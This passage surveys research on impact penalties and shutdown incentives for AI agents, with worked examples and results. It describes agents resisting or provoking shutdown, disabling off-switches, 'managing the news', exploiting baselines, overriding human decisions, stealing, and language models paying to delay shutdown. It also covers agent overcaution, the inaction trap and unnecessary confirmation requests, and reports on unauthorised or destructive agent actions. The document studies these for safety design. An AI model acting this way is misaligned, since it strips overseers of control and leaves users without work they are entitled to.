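Suppose a room has ten possible arrangements, all within reach if the agent does nothing, and travel time doesn't matter (γ = 1). The distance is 0.1 if pushing a box to the right puts one arrangement out of reach, and 0.5 if pushing it into a corner puts five out of reach. In a similar test by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with this measure took the slightly longer path that kept the box out of the corner. Agents with the simpler measure pushed it into the corner under all three baselines.

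Turner and colleagues' *attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces states with a set of other goals the agent might have had. Q_i(a) is the most reward the agent could collect on goal i after taking action a. The agent's total reward is

task reward − λ × Σ|Q_i(a) − Q_i(nothing)| / ΣQ_i(nothing).

If the agent could collect 4, 3 and 3 on three such goals after doing nothing, and 2, 3 and 4 after pushing a crate, the changes add up to 3. Dividing by 10, the total after doing nothing, gives 0.3. Unlike relative reachability, AUP also counts gains in ability, partly because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise lose.

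Turner and colleagues tested AUP on small grids, using 30 randomly generated goals. The table leaves out a test with an off-switch.

| Agent | Keeps the crate out of the corner | Avoids hitting a person | Keeps the rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, starting state | yes | yes | yes | **no** |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
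| AUP, stepwise baseline | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The agent with no penalty passed the last two tests, so the failures in bold come from the penalty. A badly chosen baseline creates harmful behaviour that the agent would not otherwise have.

In these tests, the penalty could also make an agent do nothing. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any of its other goals. The penalty before weighting was therefore exactly 1, and finishing was worth 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished.

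The 2018 results for relative reachability follow the same pattern. The agent took the sushi when the baseline was the starting state. With the inaction baseline, it put the vase back on the belt when the penalty counted travel time. It made neither mistake with the stepwise baseline. But the researchers tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one that did best on a hidden score of what the designer really wanted, and a developer who had such a score could train the agent on it directly.

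Krakovna and colleagues (2020) chose their weight without a hidden score, by taking the highest one that still let the agent complete its task. They reason that side effects matter because we may later want something else done in the same place. The agent therefore gets a bonus for the future tasks it could still complete, each worth γ^n if it would take n steps. This simple version leads to interference, since an agent that takes the sushi can still complete future tasks that involve sushi.

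The paper fixes this by also calculating n′, the number of steps the future task would take from the inaction baseline, and making the task worth γ^max(n, n′). With γ = 0.9, a task that takes 3 steps from the agent's position but 5 from the baseline is worth 0.59 instead of 0.73. If the customer has eaten the sushi in the baseline, tasks that need it are worth nothing, whatever the agent does. The paper proves that, in environments without randomness, the agent can therefore never get a larger bonus than it would by doing nothing. This suggests testing for interference in general by removing the task reward and checking whether any behaviour still scores higher than doing nothing.

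In the restaurant, the simple version interfered in every episode and the corrected version in none. These agents calculated the bonus exactly, which is feasible only in tiny environments. When a neural network estimated the bonus instead, the correction reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. In a puzzle with three boxes to keep clear of the walls, the agent with the estimated bonus still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without a bonus.

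### When doing nothing is dangerous

If doing nothing means letting go of the wheel, a moving car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues noticed in 2018 that an agent driving on a winding road would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. Suppose the agent's ability to achieve other goals is 1 if it drives on normally, 0.9 if it spills the coffee and 0 if it crashes. The table gives the penalty under each measure before weighting.

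| What the agent does | Baseline: let go of the wheel, gains and losses count | Baseline: let go of the wheel, only losses count | Baseline: follow the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on normally | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drives on and spills the coffee | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

A penalty that counts gains is lowest for crashing, while one that counts only losses is the same for all three. Both penalties give sensible results if the baseline is to keep following the road.

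Measuring side effects against doing nothing from the start of the journey helps if the car would otherwise have stayed parked. But Lindner and colleagues point out that if the agent takes over from a human driver on a motorway, doing nothing from the start also leads to a crash.

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) argue that the baseline should represent what happens by default, even if that isn't safe. It is meant to exclude harm that the agent didn't cause. This makes sense for an agent that watches someone else's accident, but an agent driving a car is responsible for what happens when it lets go of the wheel. A developer can penalise a crash separately in the task reward. Spilled coffee is harder to handle this way, because it is the kind of minor damage that a general penalty was supposed to cover.

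The main alternative is a specially designed safe default, such as following the road or slowing to a stop. Lindner and colleagues note that designing one takes expert knowledge and time and isn't always feasible. It also makes a general penalty less appealing, because the developer again has to specify good behaviour for each environment. For an agent that handles email, a reasonable default might be to ask the user, which usually takes little effort but doesn't help if a deadline passes before the user replies.

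### What developers of language-model agents do

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly looked for harmful actions by language-model agents when testing a finished agent. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents one such test, with 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The test compares the agent's changes with a list of those the user authorised, rather than with an inaction baseline. If the user asks to move a meeting, moving it is allowed, but sending outside partners notices that the user didn't ask for counts as damage. With an inaction baseline, both would be departures, and the developer would have to rely on the penalty's weight to permit one and prevent the other.

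Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change, from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Among successful runs, the rate was 12.8%. That figure includes ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward an email when two emails fit the description, where the agent should ask first and any change counts as a violation. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%.

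The researchers also measured unnecessary questions, because an agent could pass this test by always asking. When they told three models to get confirmation before acting, unauthorised changes fell by 52–71%, but the share of tasks completed dropped by 13–17 percentage points.

Under a list of authorised changes, anything not listed is forbidden. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.6 Sol model tended to assume instead that an action was allowed unless something clearly prohibited it, according to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a blog post about the model's file deletions. The post puts the model's rate of destructive actions in internal simulations at 0.019%, up from 0.003% for GPT-5.5.

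Something like the sushi problem has also appeared in a commercial product. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made during the task. An agent that took the original files as its baseline would treat those edits as damage to undo, although nothing suggests that the models calculated a baseline. In training, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for not reverting them. This directly rewards non-interference in one known situation, without using a general measure of impact.

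In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) train agents with a penalty that needs no baseline, because a program checks each action against fixed rules, such as a ban on deleting whole directories. With the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. They call this the "inaction trap", and it resembles the abstention trap described earlier. Adding a reward for results doesn't prevent it in groups where every attempt fails, because the attempts then differ only in their penalties.

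Li and Shi kept their agents from becoming passive by combining the penalty with a reward for success, credit for following the rules and a few demonstrations of good behaviour. On a set of command-line tasks, violations fell from 3.71 per episode to 0.66, while productive commands rose from about 4 to about 13. Task success was low with the penalty (9.7%) and without it (12.2%), and the difference was within the variation between runs. The results therefore give little evidence of how much the penalty would hinder an agent that usually succeeds.

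Li and Shi also advise developers to penalise harmful actions but never a lack of progress, since an agent penalised for unproductive steps can avoid the penalty by taking no steps. Penalties for harmful actions cover only the harms that someone has listed, and an agent that lets a deadline pass incurs none of them.

Other proposals return to the older idea of reversibility. *POLAR* (2026) scores a planned action by how far other available actions could undo it. An action that can be exactly reversed gets the full score, one that can only be partly remedied gets a lower score, and one with an effect outside the system gets zero. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model can't remove the difficulty of undoing a given action and only better tools can, for example by adding a way to cancel an order.

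*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies AUP's formula to language models most directly. Several weaker models, the overseers, score each candidate action. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for it and that overseer's score for a cautious baseline action. Overman and Bayati prove that if every other action carries some penalty, the agent always chooses the baseline when the weight on the penalty is high enough.

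The method adjusts the weight after each step instead of keeping it fixed. In experiments with a target of 10% violations, a violation raises the weight by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01, so the weight holds steady when one step in ten is a violation. The experiments used text adventure games in which players face moral choices. In one game, an agent with no penalty had a violation rate of 21.5% and an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 15%, the rate was 12.7% and the reward was 55.5. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the reward was 39.5, not much more than the 35.0 from always choosing the baseline.

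The proof that the method meets its target in the long run assumes that the baseline does no harm. The games have no option to do nothing, so Overman and Bayati used the action with the fewest violations as the baseline and counted only violations beyond that number. The baseline therefore counts as harmless even when every available choice hurts someone.

### The difference from bargaining

An impact penalty and a bargainer's gain both compare an outcome with what would happen otherwise. But a disagreement point is the least a bargainer will accept, whereas many impact penalties grow as the outcome moves away from the baseline in either direction. Suppose the only thing at stake is a result 0.5 better or worse than what would have happened without the agent, and λ is 1.

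| Result | Bargainer's gain over disagreement | Penalty term, gains and losses count (as in AUP) | Penalty term, only losses count (as in relative reachability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 worse | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| The same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 better | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

A bargainer would accept the last result and want more like it. The agent with the AUP penalty would rather do nothing, and the agent with the losses-only penalty is indifferent. Even the losses-only penalty differs from a minimum, because a large enough task reward can outweigh it.

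A higher disagreement payoff can also get a bargainer better terms from the other side. Changing the baseline for a side-effect penalty can't do this, because there is no other party to improve its offer.

But an agent may be able to exploit a baseline that depends on its earlier actions, much as a negotiator can gain by worsening the other side's fallback. Suppose a developer rewards improvements over the stepwise baseline and doesn't simulate delayed effects. The agent can put a vase on the conveyor belt without a penalty, then take it off just before it falls. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing at that moment, so the rescue counts as an improvement, and the agent can repeat it until the episode ends.

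Relative reachability, AUP and the corrected future-tasks method all prevent this by giving no credit for improvements. But they also give the agent no reason to do unexpected good. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent running a chemical plant discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide. A penalty that counts every change would discourage the agent from using it.

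## What payoff makes an agent accept being stopped by someone else?

In the cases so far, the agent ended the task itself by quitting, declining or reporting failure. A developer or user may also need to stop an agent, perhaps because it is pursuing the wrong goal. The agent doesn't make that decision, but it may be able to influence it, and its payoffs determine whether it gains by trying.

Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the agent. The agent is indifferent to being stopped if shutdown is also worth 10. If shutdown is worth 0, the default in reinforcement learning, the agent loses 10 when someone stops it and has a reason to resist. If shutdown is worth 15, the agent has a reason to provoke shutdown.

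Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proved in *Corrigibility* that a payoff that is too low or too high creates these incentives. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the button if the agent leaves them alone. The agent can change that chance to 10% or 90% by giving up 1 point of its work. The table shows the agent's expected payoffs, with its best choice in bold.

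| Payoff for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | **14.4** |

The payoff for being stopped can differ somewhat from 10 because interfering with the button reduces the agent's payoff. The agent leaves the button alone if the payoff for being stopped is between 7.75 and 10.25. If interfering reduces the agent's payoff by only 0.1, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. More capable agents will presumably find ways to interfere that lose them less, so the developer will have to set the payoff more precisely.

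Soares and colleagues warn that setting the payoff for shutdown too high is risky, because an agent that wants to be shut down but can't reach the button might deliberately do harm to make the programmers press it. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) nevertheless defends building agents whose goal is their own shutdown and having them do useful work to earn it. An agent that found a way to escape human control would then switch itself off. Goldstein and Robinson consider the danger of manipulation less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

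### Compensating the agent for shutdown

A fixed payoff of 10 stops working if continuing becomes worth 30, because the agent again has a reason to resist. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposes a payoff that adjusts automatically. In its example, a person has a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against humanity. An AI that valued its destruction as highly as its success would have no reason to seize the detonator.

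In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, N is the agent's score for its normal work and S is its score for shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets N. If somebody does, it gets S + f, where

f = expected N if nobody presses − expected S if somebody presses.

An agent that is shut down receives a bonus, f, equal to the value it expects from continuing minus the value it expects from a proper shutdown. Its first action determines both expectations. If it expects 10 from continuing and 2 from a proper shutdown, f is 8, which brings the total payoff for shutdown to 10. If continuing becomes worth 30, f rises to 28 and the total to 30. Before anyone presses the shutdown button, the agent therefore won't sacrifice any of its work to make a press more or less likely. After a press, f no longer depends on what the agent does, so the agent does best by shutting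 down properly.

The same compensation also makes the agent plan as though nobody will ever shut it down. Suppose there is a 90% chance of shutdown this week, and the agent can choose between a project that pays 10 today and one that pays 12 next month. It chooses the second, although its principal can expect only 1.2 from it.

The agent also has no reason to keep the off-switch working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy construction machines. Suppose that making the machines halt at a shutdown command would lower the agent's payoff by 0.01, and that omitting this feature would lower S by 1,000. The compensation would rise by the same amount as S fell, so the agent omits the feature. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent makes this choice however small the gain and however large the loss in S.

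A third fault appears when the agent can make the button press depend on a chance event that affects its payoff. Suppose a coin toss will bring it 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it first builds a device that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected value of continuing is then 10, so the agent also receives 10 in compensation after tails. It therefore builds the device. Soares and colleagues call this behavior "managing the news".

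It also matters when the developer calculates the compensation. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version that pays the agent whatever it would expect to earn after reaching the place where someone can stop it, and shows that the agent may still gain by avoiding that place. If continuing from there is worth 6 and a detour around it is worth 9, a compensation of 6 won't prevent the detour.

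But acting as though an event can't happen is sometimes useful. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this "effective disbelief" and treat it as one of three separate goals a designer might have.

### Treating the off-switch as information

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the payoff for shutdown stays at 0. The agent accepts shutdown because its goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to stop it.

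Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the human, and only the human knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The agent gains 4 over acting at once by leaving the off-switch alone, because the human decides using information the agent lacks.

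In general, the gain from waiting is

E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where U is the action's value to the human, π(U) is the chance that the human allows an action of that value, and E denotes an average over the agent's beliefs about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is never negative if the human always decides correctly, and that it is positive if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

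An agent gains less from letting a human stop it if the human makes mistakes, either stopping a good action or allowing a bad one, or if the agent is already confident. The table shows the gain for different levels of human error and agent confidence.

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which acting is better |
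|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 5.00 | 4.10 | 44% |
| 90% | 8.20 | 9.00 | 8.02 | 8.2% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.90 | 8.90 | 0.8% |

An agent that is 99% sure should override anyone who errs more than about once in 120 decisions. That may be right if its confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off-switch. But an agent that is wrongly 99% sure will override people in the same way, and people most need the switch when the agent is confidently wrong. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human who errs mainly when little is at stake, which costs less than the constant error rate used here.)

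Keeping the agent very uncertain also has a drawback. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that an agent that is too uncertain waits for approval so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies an agent that learns the human's preferences from what the human communicates. It finds that an agent without any uncertainty will disable its off-switch when the human is imperfectly rational.

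Private information can also weaken the agent's reason to wait. Suppose the agent has checked that an action is worth 10, but the human can't see the check and would stop the action because similar ones have usually gone badly. Waiting then yields 0 and acting yields 10, even though the human is reasoning sensibly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) analyses how such differences in information affect the incentive to avoid shutdown. It notes that avoiding shutdown may be a concern even when doing so maximises the payoff, because the payoff may leave out things the human cares about.

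The approach depends on the agent being uncertain about whether its goal is right. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to learn what satisfies them. The agent might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because it is uncertain only about how to produce satisfaction, not about whether satisfaction is the right goal.

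In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) is more optimistic about agents that care about human preferences. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise generally prefer to continue but prefer to stop when asked, both because the request is evidence of danger and because the agent wants to respect it. Some language models have resisted shutdown in artificial tests, although Thorstad reports that clearer instructions removed much of this resistance.

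### Having no preference about when shutdown comes

Compensation has to be exact because if an agent is indifferent between a short run and a long one, even the slightest improvement to the long run makes the agent prefer it. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to lack a preference between the two even after such improvements.

Under Thornley's behavioural definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. A customer might choose at random between pistachio ice cream and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No set of utilities can represent this, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint, whose utilities must differ. Economists call such preferences *incomplete*.

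A *trajectory* is the sequence of everything an agent encounters and does until shutdown. Under Thornley's condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), an agent can prefer one two-hour trajectory to another, but has no preference between a two-hour trajectory and a one-hour trajectory. Because the agent never weighs longer trajectories against shorter ones, a developer doesn't have to find the right payoff for shutdown.

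It would be alarming if such an agent chose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it. Thornley replies that a competent agent in the real world can't be certain when shutdown will come, so every option leaves some chance of shutdown at each possible time. He also assumes that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference among them. From this he proves *neutrality*, which roughly means that the agent never gives anything up to shift the likely time of shutdown.

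His example is a badly trained agent that cares only about making paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip.

| | Total if shutdown comes early | Total if shutdown comes late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | **1.8** |

An agent that maximises its expected total of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each time of shutdown, and in both cases allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip. Thornley compares the neutral agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment. That person still plans for an early death, whereas an agent with Armstrong's compensation plans as though shutdown will never come.

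An agent that ignores its chances of being shut down can act recklessly. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2. If it stays in operation, it will earn another $100 either way. It has a 99% chance of staying in operation if it works honestly and a 1% chance if it steals, so the expected totals are $100 and $3. The neutral agent steals, because theft brings in $1 more whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley accepts that this is a drawback but notes that the agent will let people shut it down and retrain it not to steal.

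Neutrality also doesn't rule out every kind of resistance. An agent might build a factory on top of its off-switch because that is the best site, so Thornley would provide several ways to shut it down. An agent might also take surviving an attempt to resist as evidence of its own power. If it then expected to make 10 paperclips instead of 2, resisting would look better in the late column, and neutrality would no longer rule it out. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, because surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. Like an agent with compensation, a neutral agent can sometimes gain by managing the news, but only if it can commit itself in advance.

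*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with the uncertainty of the off-switch game. It models an assistant that receives a person's preferences and an instruction about shutdown. One of its conditions is that preferences about outcomes and about shutdown shouldn't depend on each other.

### Training agents to be neutral

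To train an agent this way, a developer has it repeat the same task many times without remembering its earlier choices, and lowers the reward for lengths it has chosen often. With two possible lengths, the reward in round i is

0.9^(a − (i − 1)/2) × the share of the available coins collected,

where a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length. The share counts only coins that are within reach in a run of that length. If the agent chose the long run in all four of the first rounds, the fifth-round multiplier is 0.81 for another long run and 1.23 for a short one. Because the agent can't remember which length is due, its best policy is to choose at random and then collect as many coins as it can.

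*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al., 2025) found that this reward worked for simple agents collecting coins on a small grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) trained neural-network agents on many grids and tested them on new ones. On a scale where 1 means choosing evenly between two lengths, agents with an ordinary reward scored 0 and agents with the new reward scored about 0.75. The agents with the new reward also collected 11% or 18% more of the coins available for the length they had chosen, depending on the training algorithm. The researchers suspect that random choice kept the agents from learning the training grids too closely.

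A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds two 8-billion-parameter language models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. The researchers trained them on written choices, such as whether to finish a memo by the default time or ask for more time to write a better one. After training, the probability of choosing a longer run fell from 99.5% to 48.7% for Qwen3 and from 78.9% to 50.2% for Llama 3.1.

The harder test gave the models a kind of choice they hadn't seen in training. They could accept a lower score at every possible shutdown time in return for a better chance of being shut down late, as in the paperclip example.

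| | Qwen3 before, after | Llama 3.1 before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62%, 30% | 42%, 23% |
| Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59%, 1% | 53%, 0% |

A fully neutral agent would never sacrifice score to influence shutdown, so probabilities of 30% and 23% leave a lot of room for failure if an agent faces the choice repeatedly. Llama 3.1 also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score at every possible shutdown time. It may have learned partly to avoid anything that affects shutdown, which is a different rule from neutrality. Both models were answering multiple-choice questions, not carrying out real tasks.

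Thorstad's main objection is that neutrality imposes a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. An agent trained to choose short and long runs equally often does so even if the long run offers a thousand times as many coins. The usefulness scores don't show this loss, because they compare each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total coins would be a more natural measure, but an agent that maximised it would always choose the longer run.

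Thornley argues that the loss should be smaller in practice, when an agent can't be sure how long it will run. Suppose it can earn $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. If the agent gives each possible shutdown time equal weight, the first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested how much neutral agents achieve overall when run length varies.
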